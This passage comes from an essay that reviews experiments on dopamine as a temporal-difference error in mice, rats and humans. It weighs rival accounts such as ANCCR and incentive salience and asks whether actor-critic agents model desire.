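In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) tested this in mice. They worked mainly on the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum, where some neurons have a type of dopamine receptor called D1. They made these D1 neurons sensitive to light, stimulated them in untrained mice with seven patterns of light pulses, and measured the dopamine system's response.

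When a steady train of pulses began, dopamine rose briefly, and when it ended, dopamine fell below its resting level. When the stimulation started strong and faded, dopamine jumped and then stayed low during the fade. When the stimulation built up gradually, dopamine rose only a little and then dropped sharply at the end. The activity of the D1 neurons, by contrast, tracked the light stimulation.

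The table shows what δ would do if the activity of the D1 neurons were the value, V.

| Value before and after a step | δ if γ = 1 | δ if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1, then 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2, then 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1, then 0 | −1 | −1 |

With γ at 1, δ is just the derivative of value, so it is zero whenever value is steady. With γ below 1, δ is slightly negative when value is steady, and more so when that value is higher. During long trains of pulses, dopamine did settle below its resting level, and it settled lower when the pulses came faster. A model with one subtraction and an adjustable γ accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in held-out data. Fixing γ at 1 made the fit worse, and adding more subtractions did not improve it. For single neurons, the best estimate of γ was 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much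 as an immediate one. Campbell and colleagues cite one earlier estimate of 0.56 in mice and another of about 0.9.

These mice had learned nothing about the stimulation. In a trained animal, many parts of the brain have learned about the task, and any of them might shape the dopamine response. Here the researchers controlled the input, and the subtraction still appeared, so the wiring between the striatum and the midbrain seems to perform it.

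The critic still has to learn its values. In another experiment, mice smelled an odour and then, on 75% of trials, received stimulation of their dopamine fibres in place of a reward. Over many days, the D1 neurons came to respond more strongly to that odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, as a critic's estimate should. Dopamine neurons also began to respond to the odour, and their activity dipped when the expected stimulation did not come. But these responses were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water, perhaps because the stimulation was too local or because it lacked something that a natural reward supplies.

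The team also used a drug to silence the nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect real water after an odour. Their dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and much more to the expected water, while their response to unexpected water did not change. This is what should happen if the region supplies *V*. Silencing it would lower *V*, so the error at the expected water would rise from *r* − *V* towards *r*, while the error at unexpected water would barely change because *V* was already small there.

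### Extra water with and without warning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) compared temporal-difference models with a rival account. Mice smelled odour A on 40% of trials, and water followed it 75% of the time. Odour B came on 20% of trials and led to nothing, and the other 40% of trials were blank. The mice learned to lick in anticipation when they smelled A. Then one group began to get water without warning on 75% of the blank trials. A second group got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. Odour A still led to water 75% of the time for both groups.

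The mice that got unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to the odour fell. The mice that got announced water licked as much as before, and their dopamine response to A fell by less. The dopamine recordings came from eight mice in the first group and five in the second.

On a temporal-difference model, the response to A is the value just after the odour appears minus the value just before. Unannounced water can arrive without any odour, so it makes waiting more valuable. Announced water raises the value of waiting less, because odour C has to come first and the water is further off. For a rough illustration, suppose that water loses half its value over the delay between odour and water, and half again over the wait for a trial to begin. Counting only the next trial's water gives these figures:

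| Extra water | Value just before odour A | Value just after | δ at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| Unannounced | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Announced by odour C | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.225 |

According to a simpler theory, animals learn how much a cue changes the chance of reward. Before the extra water, the chance was 0.75 with odour A and 0 without it, a difference of 0.75. The extra water raised the chance without A to 0.5 in both groups, so the difference fell to 0.25 in both. So this theory can't explain why the groups behaved differently.

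The success of the temporal-difference models depended on how they represented the wait between trials. A version that did not represent the wait predicted no change in the response to A, and a version in which the mouse kept perfect time during the wait predicted a drop in both groups. The best version assumed that the mouse is unsure how far through the wait it is and grows more expectant as time passes. The mice's licking supports this. After odour B, which signalled that no water would come for some time, the mice that were getting unannounced water stopped licking and then slowly started again.

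This leaves a worry that researchers could make almost any temporal-difference model fit the data by choosing suitable states. Qian and colleagues partly answered it by using the temporal-difference error to train small neural networks whose only inputs were the odours and the water. The networks developed similar states on their own and closely matched the dopamine data.

### Learning backwards from rewards

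The rival account is ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", which Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and others proposed in 2022. A temporal-difference learner predicts what will follow a cue, whereas on ANCCR an animal looks back from a reward for what came before it. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, the model compares the strength of the memory of a cue when rewards arrive with its strength in general. If the memory is stronger when rewards arrive, the cue is a candidate cause.

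Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain how this backward knowledge yields a forward prediction:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone comes before every reward, so the backward probability is 1, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, so the forward probability is 0.1. If rewards then stop, the forward probability falls to 0 and the animal stops responding to the tone. The backward probability stays at 1 because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives. ANCCR can thus explain why animals relearn an old association so quickly once rewards return.

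In Qian's experiment, half of all the water came after odour A in both groups, so ANCCR started from the same backward probability for both and predicted similar responses. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference between the groups.

Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice may have treated odours A and C as partly the same, because both came before water. If so, all announced water still followed a "water odour", which would protect the association with A, while unannounced water would weaken it. They point out that Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually fast, as expected if they were generalising from A. The reply is reasonable, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR, much as Qian and colleagues added one about the wait between trials.

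The best evidence for ANCCR comes from a test of a different prediction. If animals update the backward association only at rewards, then rewards that arrive without the cue should erase it. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar water half the time. For one group, they then played the first tone without reward until the mice stopped licking. For another group, they did the same but mixed in rewarded trials with the second tone. Later, both groups went through a period in which neither tone was rewarded. When the rewards returned, the first group relearned the first tone within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had originally, and 40% of its mice never started licking for that tone again. Dopamine responses followed the same pattern.

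Some temporal-difference models can explain fast relearning if mice infer a hidden change of context and keep the old association for when the old context returns. This idea was tested on a third group of mice. For the first five days they heard only the unrewarded first tone, like the first group, and on later days only the second tone, with rewards. If inferring a new context had preserved the old association, the later rewards should not have changed it. But these mice were slower to relearn the first tone than the second.

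*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each pairing of cue and reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets a reward every minute and another every ten minutes, the first has 60 pairings in an hour and the second has six, but both learn about the same amount. A critic with a fixed learning rate would make ten times as many corrections in the first case. A programmer could make the rate depend on the time between rewards, but the temporal-difference method gives no reason to do so.

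The evidence does not settle whether dopamine carries a temporal-difference error. ANCCR predicted the effect of rewards on forgotten associations, and the temporal-difference models that Jeong's team tried did not account for the full set of results. But Campbell's experiments show that dopamine neurons in untrained mice compute something very close to a discounted difference. Both findings could be right if the circuit computes such a difference but the learning it triggers also runs backwards from rewards.

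If ANCCR is right, a reward theorist could still say that food is a reward because it produces dopamine release and so drives learning. But an actor-critic agent would be a poor model of that learning, because a standard critic stores no record of which cues came before a reward, and its δ corrects an estimate instead of starting a search for causes.

### Dopamine that climbs towards an expected reward

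Researchers reported in 2013 that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, this rise should not occur under the classic model, because a fully expected approach brings no surprises. Some researchers took these ramps as evidence that dopamine carries value or motivation instead of an error.

One way to reconcile dopamine ramps with temporal-difference error is to assume that value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Suppose an animal passes four places with values of 0.06, 0.25, 0.56 and 1. Without discounting, the errors between them are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44, which form a ramp. But if the critic had a separate estimate for each place, each error would raise the estimate for the place before it, and with enough practice the ramp would disappear. This explanation therefore also needs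 a reason why learning stops short, for example that the critic can't adjust each estimate independently.

Planning might also explain the ramp. An animal that knows the route might quickly work out the value of the next place, while its learned estimate for the current place, which δ subtracts, catches up slowly. Suppose food worth 1 lies three steps away and γ is 0.9. If planning already gives the correct values but the learned estimates are all still 0, the errors on the three steps are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They fall to 0 once the learned estimates are correct. On this account, a ramp could last well after the animal knew its way, but it should fade with long practice.

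Campbell and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that dopamine ramps follow the rate of change of a hidden quantity. This favours the view that dopamine carries an error rather than value itself, but it doesn't explain why the error persists. If the error persists because of planning, it depends on the animal's model of its surroundings, and a standard actor-critic agent has no such model.

### Errors about sounds that lead to nothing

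A standard critic learns nothing from sounds that never lead to a reward, because every reward is 0, every value stays at 0, and δ is 0 at every step. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that rats had dopamine responses to such sounds, and that the responses depended on whether the rats could predict the sounds.

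The rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no food. At first all four sounds raised dopamine. The responses shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine merely marked novelty, but those to the predictable sounds, B and D, shrank faster. When the researchers reversed the order for a second set of rats, the responses to B and D returned at once. For a third set, they changed the pairings so that A led to D and C led to B. The response to the second sound rose again, but more slowly, which suggests that the rats had learned which particular sound to expect.

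When B later led to food, dopamine at the same recording sites showed the usual reward error, with the response to the food shrinking and the response to B growing. So the two kinds of error can occur in the same region.

Costa and colleagues argue that if new sounds had a small value for rats because they might be useful, the responses to A and C should have grown with training, as responses to a cue for food do, but they didn't. They suggest that dopamine signals errors about several features of events, including value. A critic can do something like this if it predicts many quantities instead of reward alone and computes a separate error for each.

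Once normal rats had learned that B predicted food, they checked the food port more during A than during C, so they had apparently inferred that A might lead to food. But their dopamine responses to A and C were about the same. If dopamine release had carried only an error about inferred value, the response to A should have been larger.

### Several critics at once

Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one monkey neuron whose activity best fit a γ of 0.66 and another whose activity best fit a γ of 0, which counts only immediate rewards. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals discounted future rewards more steeply towards the upper, outer part of the striatum. Campbell and colleagues' estimates for mice showed the opposite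 trend, with γ closer to 1 in the dorsal (upper) striatum, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Having many discount factors could be useful. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that a group of learners with different values of γ can together discount the future as people and animals tend to, steeply at first and then more gently. For example, if two learners have γ of 0.9 and 0.5, delaying a reward of 1 from one step to two cuts the average of their values by 24%, from 0.7 to 0.53, while delaying it from ten steps to eleven cuts the average by only 10%. A single γ can't do this, because it cuts the value by the same percentage at every step.

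The errors may also differ by type of reward. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that animals learn separate values for things such as food and water and weight them by current need. An animal that becomes thirsty can then prefer water without relearning its value. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons will carry errors about some types of reward more than others.

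These findings keep the temporal-difference error but imply that there are several, because each learner still subtracts an old estimate from a new one. This complicates the idea that the strength of a desire is the amount its object contributes to the learning signal, since there is no longer a single signal. A distant reward could contribute a lot to a signal with a long time horizon and almost nothing to one with a short horizon. A reward theorist would have to say how the contributions combine.

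### An error or a setting for learning speed

Dopamine might adjust the learning rate, α, which multiplies the temporal-difference error, rather than carry the error itself. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* argues for this view.

The views differ on what extra dopamine should do when things go worse than expected. Suppose the error is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the estimate falls by 0.05. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the estimate falls by 0.1. If it instead adds 0.5 to the error, the error becomes 0 and the estimate doesn't change. Recording alone can't easily separate these possibilities, because a surprising event may both produce a large error and call for faster learning. The paper therefore used artificial stimulation of dopamine to tell them apart.

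If the learning-rate view is right, dopamine corresponds to the learning rate α, not the temporal-difference error δ. An actor-critic agent also has an α, but it is usually a constant the programmer chose, and it carries no information about whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. Juice could then affect how fast a monkey learns without being something its learning favours.

### Does the brain have a separate actor?

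Many neuroscientists have matched the critic to the ventral striatum and the actor to the dorsal striatum. In earlier brain-imaging studies, the ventral striatum showed reward prediction errors both when people passively learned what a cue predicted and when they had to choose. The dorsal striatum tended to show them mainly when people had to choose. This pattern is expected if the two regions play those roles.

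Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, examined more closely which error each region carries. An actor-critic agent has errors about the value of states, and a Q-learning agent has errors about the value of actions. Suppose someone in a state is equally likely to take an action worth 1 or one worth 0, so the state is worth 0.5. If they take the better action and get 1, the error for the state is 0.5, but the error for the action is 0.

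The two errors are usually hard to tell apart because they tend to rise and fall together. The researchers therefore designed a task in which some pictures required a choice and others led to the next picture without one. The final picture brought money or nothing. The researchers scanned 39 people and left out four whose choices didn't respond to the outcomes at all.

In the remaining 35 people, the ventral striatum showed both errors about states and errors about actions. In the 20 people who learned best, errors about states also appeared in the dorsal striatum and in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. This fits an actor-critic model, in which the same error trains both the actor and the critic. The errors about actions suggest that another system learns action values directly, alongside the actor-critic system.

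The evidence for an actor is weaker than this suggests. The researchers' combined model explained people's choices only slightly better than simple Q-learning. The scans measured blood oxygen, not dopamine, and a direct comparison did not show that errors about states fit midbrain activity better than errors about actions. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found that dopamine in the outer part of the dorsal striatum most closely resembled errors about action values, which a standard actor does not store.

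Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found another type of error in the tail (rear end) of the striatum. Mice heard a cloud of high or low tones and had to go left or right for a reward. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to rewards.

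The researchers interpret this signal as an action prediction error, which reflects how unexpected an action was in the circumstances. If a mouse goes left when the predicted chance of doing so was 0.3, the error would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Once practice has raised the predicted chance to 0.95, the error would be only 0.05. The measured signal also shrank as the mice learned, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the movement was the same. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it.

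A system that learns only from this error strengthens whatever the animal already does. In the researchers' simulations, such a system alone kept choosing left and right at random and never learned the task, but it sped up learning when combined with an actor and critic. The actor and critic first found the right responses, and the other system then took them over as habits. Results in mice fit this order. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training and began to disrupt choices consistently once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

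### Which errors matter for desire?

Reward theorists have to say which of these signals counts as reward. If every rise in dopamine did, Costa's rats would have wanted to hear unexpected sounds, and Greenstreet's mice would have wanted to turn left whenever turning left was unusual, neither of which is plausible. The mice resemble Quinn's man with the radios, because doing something makes them more disposed to do it again, whether or not it gets them anything they want.

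Schroeder can avoid this by requiring the signal to drive reward-based learning specifically. But then the presence of dopamine isn't enough to identify the signal. Location doesn't fully identify it either, because Costa's team found errors about neutral sounds and food at the same sites. The theory needs an account of what the signal computes, and the temporal-difference error is the most developed one. The evidence for it is strongest in the nucleus accumbens, where Campbell's team found both value-like activity and the subtraction.

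An actor-critic agent fits this narrower version of the theory well, because its δ contains only reward and value, with no errors about sounds or movements to separate out. But the agent models only one part of what dopamine does, so it will lack any feature of desire that depends on the other parts.

The narrower version weakens Schroeder's natural-kind argument, which relies on the dopamine system being the common cause of desire's effects. If dopamine in the tail of the striatum builds habits through repetition alone, some of that system's effects on action are not effects of desire. Evidence that dopamine influences an animal's behavior is then not enough to show that the animal is acting on a desire.

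## Does dopamine act as an error, as a reward or as motivation?

Recordings can show that dopamine rises and falls as δ does, but not how these changes affect the animal. A burst of dopamine when the monkey gets juice might correct the monkey's expectations, as δ corrects a critic's value estimates. The monkey's brain might instead register the burst as good in itself, which would make it more like the reward *r*. Or the burst might push the monkey to act immediately, in which case its counterpart would be something in the actor. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to change dopamine themselves and see what the animal does.

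Drugs act too slowly for this, because an error lasts only a fraction of a second. Many recent studies therefore use optogenetics. Researchers use a virus to give dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein, and shine light on them through an implanted optical fibre. Depending on the protein, the light makes the neurons fire or stops them from firing at a chosen moment in a trial.

### Bringing back blocked learning

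A rat that hears a sound and then gets sugar will learn that the sound predicts sugar, with or without an added burst of dopamine. A good test of whether dopamine causes learning therefore needs a situation in which the rat would normally learn little. Blocking provides one. Once a sound fully predicts sugar, the error when the sugar arrives is zero, so the rat learns little about a lamp that comes on with the sound. If the rat does learn about the lamp when it receives extra dopamine with the sugar, the dopamine caused the learning.

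Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, ran this test in rats. The rats learned over about two weeks that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port. For four more days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the researchers used light to stimulate one group's dopamine neurons for a second, at 20 pulses per second, each time the sugar water arrived. The first time the lamp came on alone, these rats spent more time at the port than two control groups. One control group lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for the stimulation to work, and the other received its stimulation between trials, so extra dopamine alone was not enough. The effect was modest, and over three test trials the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

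The team also tested the opposite case, in which the sugar fails to come. Rats normally stop visiting the port, as expected from a negative error. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar was due visited less than before, but still more than the controls. Some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation, so the dopamine had done more than briefly excite the rats. If the missing sugar produces an error of −1 and the stimulation adds 0.5, the remaining error of −0.5 would slow the unlearning without stopping it.

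These experiments concern dopamine at the time of the reward. Temporal-difference learning also needs an error at the cue, so that the animal can learn about whatever precedes the cue. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a test in which rats learned that one cue predicted food and were then given a new cue just before the first one. Rats normally come to respond to the new cue as well, but they responded to it less when researchers silenced dopamine neurons as the first cue began.

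That result is ambiguous, since dopamine at the cue might carry the prediction of food, *V*, and without a prediction there would be no error either. The researchers therefore silenced dopamine at the same moment in a blocking test. If dopamine carried the prediction, silencing it would have made the food surprising again, with an error of 1 − 0 = 1, and the rats would have learned about the added cue. The rats did not learn about it, so the burst at a cue seems to be an error rather than the prediction itself. A supporter of Pober's theory therefore cannot simply identify that burst with the desire.

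### Surprise or a bigger reward?

Steinberg's main result might also be explained by the stimulation making the sugar better or counting as a second reward. The rat would then have got more than it expected, and its brain would have produced an error in the ordinary way. To check, the researchers gave rats two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally, and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

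*Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test. In the main group of rats, stimulation accompanied the food from the start, while the rats were learning about the first cue, and continued unchanged when the researchers added the second cue. If the stimulation were a reward, the rats should already have come to expect it by then and had nothing left to learn about the second cue.

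The rats learned about the blocked cue anyway, spending about as much time at the food port during it as during a control cue that nothing had blocked. In three comparison groups, rats spent at least 10 percentage points less of their time at the port during the blocked cue than during the control cue. One of these groups received stimulation with the food that followed the control cue, but responded to that cue no more than the other groups did. Usypchuk and colleagues take this as further evidence that stimulation does not make food more valuable. But this evidence is weak, because an added error should also have strengthened learning about the control cue, unless that learning was already close to its limit.

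The main finding depends on what kind of error the stimulation produces. The table gives the error at the food when the second cue first appears, assuming that food is worth 1, the stimulation is worth 0.5, and the rats have fully learned the first cue.

| What the stimulation does | Stimulation begins with the second cue | Stimulation throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to the reward | 0.5 | 0 |
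| Adds 0.5 to the error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Holds the error at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows are the same because adding 0.5 to *r* also adds 0.5 to δ. In both cases the critic raises its estimate for the first cue to 1.5, which cancels the extra 0.5. Only an error that expectation cannot cancel fits the rats' behaviour. Stimulating the neurons directly with light could plausibly produce such an error, because the light makes them fire regardless of the signals they receive from the rest of the brain.

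The rats may, however, never have properly learned to expect the stimulation. In Campbell's mice, dopamine neurons responded only weakly to an odour that predicted stimulation, even after many days. If Usypchuk's rats learned equally slowly, the stimulation could have been a reward and still have surprised them when the second cue arrived. The experiment therefore supports the error view but does not settle the question. But in *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary on a study that separated the two possibilities, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) write that the study confirms that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error, and not simply by changing how valuable the reward seems.

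### An error that never goes away

If an animal can produce at will an error that expectation cannot cancel, it should do so more and more often. Suppose a standard actor with a learning rate β of 0.5 gets an error of 0.5 every time it presses a lever. Each press then raises its preference for pressing by 0.25. If it starts out indifferent between pressing and waiting, its probability of pressing will be 0.73 after four presses and 0.99 after twenty. Weaker stimulation would slow this learning, but the agent would still end up pressing as much as it could.

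Rats do not behave like this. Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues (2019), in *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, let rats work for stimulation of different strengths. At middling strengths, the rats settled at a middling rate and stayed there, both the 26 that worked for electrical stimulation of a bundle of nerve fibres and the nine that worked for optical stimulation of dopamine neurons. The electrode might excite neurons that carry *r*, which would explain the electrical result because the error would fade as the rat came to expect the reward. But dopamine release should then have faded too, and it continued throughout, although the team recorded dopamine and behaviour together in only two rats. A later article from the group, *Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?* (2023), again reports steady, less than maximal work for repeated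 optical stimulation.

Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 article, suggested that as the rat comes to expect the stimulation, dopamine neurons that the light does not reach might fire less and so offset the ones it does reach. Shizgal and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because dopamine neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, so their firing cannot fall much. Forgetting could also limit how often the rat presses. If the actor in the example lost a tenth of its preference between presses, the preference would level off at 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. With stimulation half as strong, it would level off at 1.25, which gives a probability of 0.78. The rats showed this pattern, but a standard actor does not forget.

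Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, reviews evidence that animals form expectations about stimulation. Once a cue reliably precedes the stimulation, the dopamine neurons respond to the cue, and their activity dips if the stimulation doesn't follow. Schultz concludes that the stimulation works like a positive error. The dip would also occur if the stimulation were a reward, so the finding shows more clearly that dopamine can train predictions than whether it acts as an error or a reward.

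### Do animals want the dopamine itself?

A standard agent uses δ to adjust itself, but the reward it tries to collect is *r*. Rats and mice, however, will work hard for stimulation of their dopamine systems. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* dates the discovery that animals will work for electrical brain stimulation to 1954. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice quickly learned to press a lever that switched on their dopamine neurons for five seconds, and they showed no sign of ever having had enough. This looks like evidence that dopamine is a reward.

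Whether dopamine acts as an error, a reward or motivation may depend on how fast the neurons fire. The mice in that study received 50 pulses a second, but *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a natural error signal typically amounts to firing at 10 to 20 times a second for about half a second. The study compared 20 pulses a second in six rats with 50 in five. Rats in both groups pressed when one press produced one second of stimulation. When the requirement rose to an average of five presses and later ten, the 50-pulse rats kept pressing about as much as they did for food. The 20-pulse rats largely stopped, although they kept working for food that required as many presses.

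The rats had also learned that one sound meant food and another meant stimulation. When the sound for food came on, rats in both groups pressed the food lever more. The sound for 50-pulse stimulation made rats press the stimulation lever more, but the sound for 20-pulse stimulation did not increase pressing on either lever.

The slower stimulation was strong enough to restore learning about a redundant cue in a blocking test with nine other rats, as it had been for Steinberg. The neurons fired about the same number of times at both rates, so the number of firings doesn't explain the difference between them. At 50 pulses the firing came in a tighter burst and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

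So a rat can learn from dopamine at a natural rate without being willing to work hard for it, as we would expect if dopamine acts as δ. Millard and colleagues go further and argue that it does not function as a reward comparable to food. But the rats did press for it when it took few presses, and pressing takes effort, so it could still be a reward, though too small for the rats to press ten times for it. The test with the sounds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a sound can hardly revive lever pressing that the rats had mostly abandoned.

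The same experiments also count against equating dopamine with a standard critic's error. Following the blocking test, the researchers made some of the rats ill after they ate the food that had come with the stimulation. Those rats then visited the port less when they heard the cue, because they had learned which food it predicted. A standard critic would have stored only a number for the cue, and would have lowered that number only after encountering the food again in the task. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which cues paired with stimulated dopamine became linked to the events that followed but did not become valuable in themselves. If that holds generally, dopamine is an error signal for a learner that learns which events lead to which, and a standard actor-critic agent does not learn this.

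### Wanting without liking or learning

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine gives things *incentive salience*, which makes a thing, or a cue for it, attract the animal's attention and draw the animal towards it. They deny that dopamine's main function is to drive learning. They call incentive salience "wanting", in quotation marks, to separate it from a considered desire for a goal. They also distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of getting the thing, and from learning what predicts it.

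Their case against explaining dopamine as liking or learning rests partly on rats in which they had destroyed nearly all the dopamine supply to the striatum. These rats would not eat and would have starved without a feeding tube. Yet when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as other rats do. They could also still learn to dislike a sweet taste that had been followed by illness. They seemed to have lost the motivation to eat but could still enjoy food and do at least one kind of learning about it. Tan gives the reverse example of rats that ate without seeming to enjoy their food.

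A later experiment, by Berridge and Mike Robinson, is even harder to explain with a learned value. Rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of very salty water in the mouth, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of it. A critic that had stored a value of −1 for the lever would have needed at least one pleasant taste of salt to start raising that value. A more elaborate learner could reproduce the rats' behaviour by keeping a separate estimate for salt and weighting it by current need, as the *Reward Bases* model does.

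Rats also differ in how they respond to a cue. When a lever signals food, some rats approach the lever, while others go to where the food will arrive. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, but it seems to attract only the first. Steinberg and colleagues mention evidence that dopamine is needed for a cue to become attractive but not for learning what it predicts.

The blocking experiments count against the stronger claim that dopamine has no part in learning. A burst of dopamine when rats received sugar changed their behavior a day later, long after the burst had ended. The rats without dopamine show only that some learning can happen without it. The evidence does support the claim that dopamine also affects how strongly an animal is drawn to something now, and this effect has no obvious counterpart in δ.

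### Does dopamine affect what an animal is doing now?

If dopamine only drives learning, a larger burst at a cue should change the animal's behaviour on later trials but not on the current one. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) looked for an immediate effect in data from earlier studies of mice that licked in anticipation of water.

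In the extra-water experiment by Qian and colleagues, unannounced water made the error at odour A smaller without changing the odour's value, and the mice licked less. Licking is usually assumed to follow the value of the cue, but a simple task cannot test this, because a fully trained cue with a value of 1 also produces an error of 1. Licking after the odour also varied from trial to trial with the dopamine response to it, with an average correlation of 0.33 in 14 mice that had finished training. Even between trials, when there was no odour, licking tended to increase in the quarter of a second after a spontaneous peak in dopamine, though not reliably in mice that were getting announced water.

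Correlations like these could have other causes. A mouse that smells the odour poorly on one trial might have both a smaller dopamine response and a lower expectation of water. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) used force sensors to detect small movements in mice whose heads were held still. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, they argue that dopamine activity in such tasks reflects the animal's performance rather than its learning. If so, dopamine and licking might rise together because both are tied to the same bout of movement.

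The best evidence for a direct effect comes from an earlier experiment that Hennig and colleagues reinterpret. Researchers silenced dopamine neurons at the cue on a random half of trials, and the mice licked less on those trials than on the others. Any effect through learning would have carried over to later trials of both kinds, so it could not explain this difference. In simulations, the difference appeared in a model where licking followed the error, but not in one where it followed value.

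Other findings limit what this direct effect can be. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, found that changes in dopamine lasting less than a second were neither necessary nor sufficient to set how vigorously mice moved a forelimb once the movement was under way. The two results are compatible if dopamine influences whether and how often a mouse responds to a cue, but not the force of a movement it has already begun. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that each burst energises whatever the animal is doing. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* found that prediction errors sped up or slowed down a reach in progress, and proposed dopamine as a possible mechanism. Given Liu's result, something other than a brief change in striatal dopamine may be responsible.

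Dopamine could also affect vigour over longer periods. *Safety out of control* points out that the average temporal-difference error equals the average rate of reward, much as the errors on each juice trial add up to the juice. An animal could therefore estimate how rich its surroundings are by averaging its recent errors. If a drop of juice comes every ten seconds, an animal that dawdles for two seconds loses a fifth of a drop, and if one comes every five seconds, it loses two fifths. Slow changes in dopamine levels might signal when hurrying is worthwhile. This requires only an average of recent errors, but a standard actor neither computes nor uses one.

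### What the analogy loses

A standard temporal-difference error has no direct motivating effect. The trained agent presses a lever with a probability of 0.88 when the light comes on. If a programmer removes the error at the light, the probability on that trial is still 0.88. The error at the light trains the critic's estimate for the period before the light and the actor's preference for whatever the agent did then. In mice, however, the response to a cue became weaker when researchers silenced dopamine at that cue.

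A designer could make an agent behave more like the mice, for example by having the actor multiply its preferences by 1 + δ before choosing. An error of 1 at the light would then double the preference for pressing from 2 to 4 and raise the probability of pressing from 0.88 to 0.98. Removing the error would return the probability to 0.88 at once. The signal would therefore influence the agent's current choices as well as train it. But an ordinary actor-critic agent lacks this addition, so the signal's influence on current choices can't be used to argue that such an agent has desires.

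The loss is moderate for Arpaly and Schroeder because they count action as only an effect of desire, so an agent whose learning signal never prompts action could still have desires. But Schroeder looked to the dopamine system because it helps to produce all of desire's usual effects. In a standard agent, the corresponding signal produces only learning, and it affects action only through learning.

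Pober's theory has more support in animals than in machines. In animals, a cue that raises expected reward produces a burst of dopamine, and the burst makes the animal respond more, so expectation can influence action at the time. In a standard actor-critic agent, the same rise in expected reward, *V*, produces the same kind of signal, the error δ, but δ does not affect the action the agent is about to take. If Berridge and Robinson are right that wanting is a pull that dopamine exerts in the moment, then neither δ nor the critic that computes it produces wanting in the agent.

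## Where reward comes from in animals and in artificial agents

Computing the temporal-difference error requires a reward, *r*. The circuit that Campbell's team found in mice may explain how a brain subtracts one value from another, but it doesn't explain how a mouthful of water comes to count as a reward. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw's view that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. For thirst, though, researchers have worked out much of the process.

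### From the blood to the dopamine neurons

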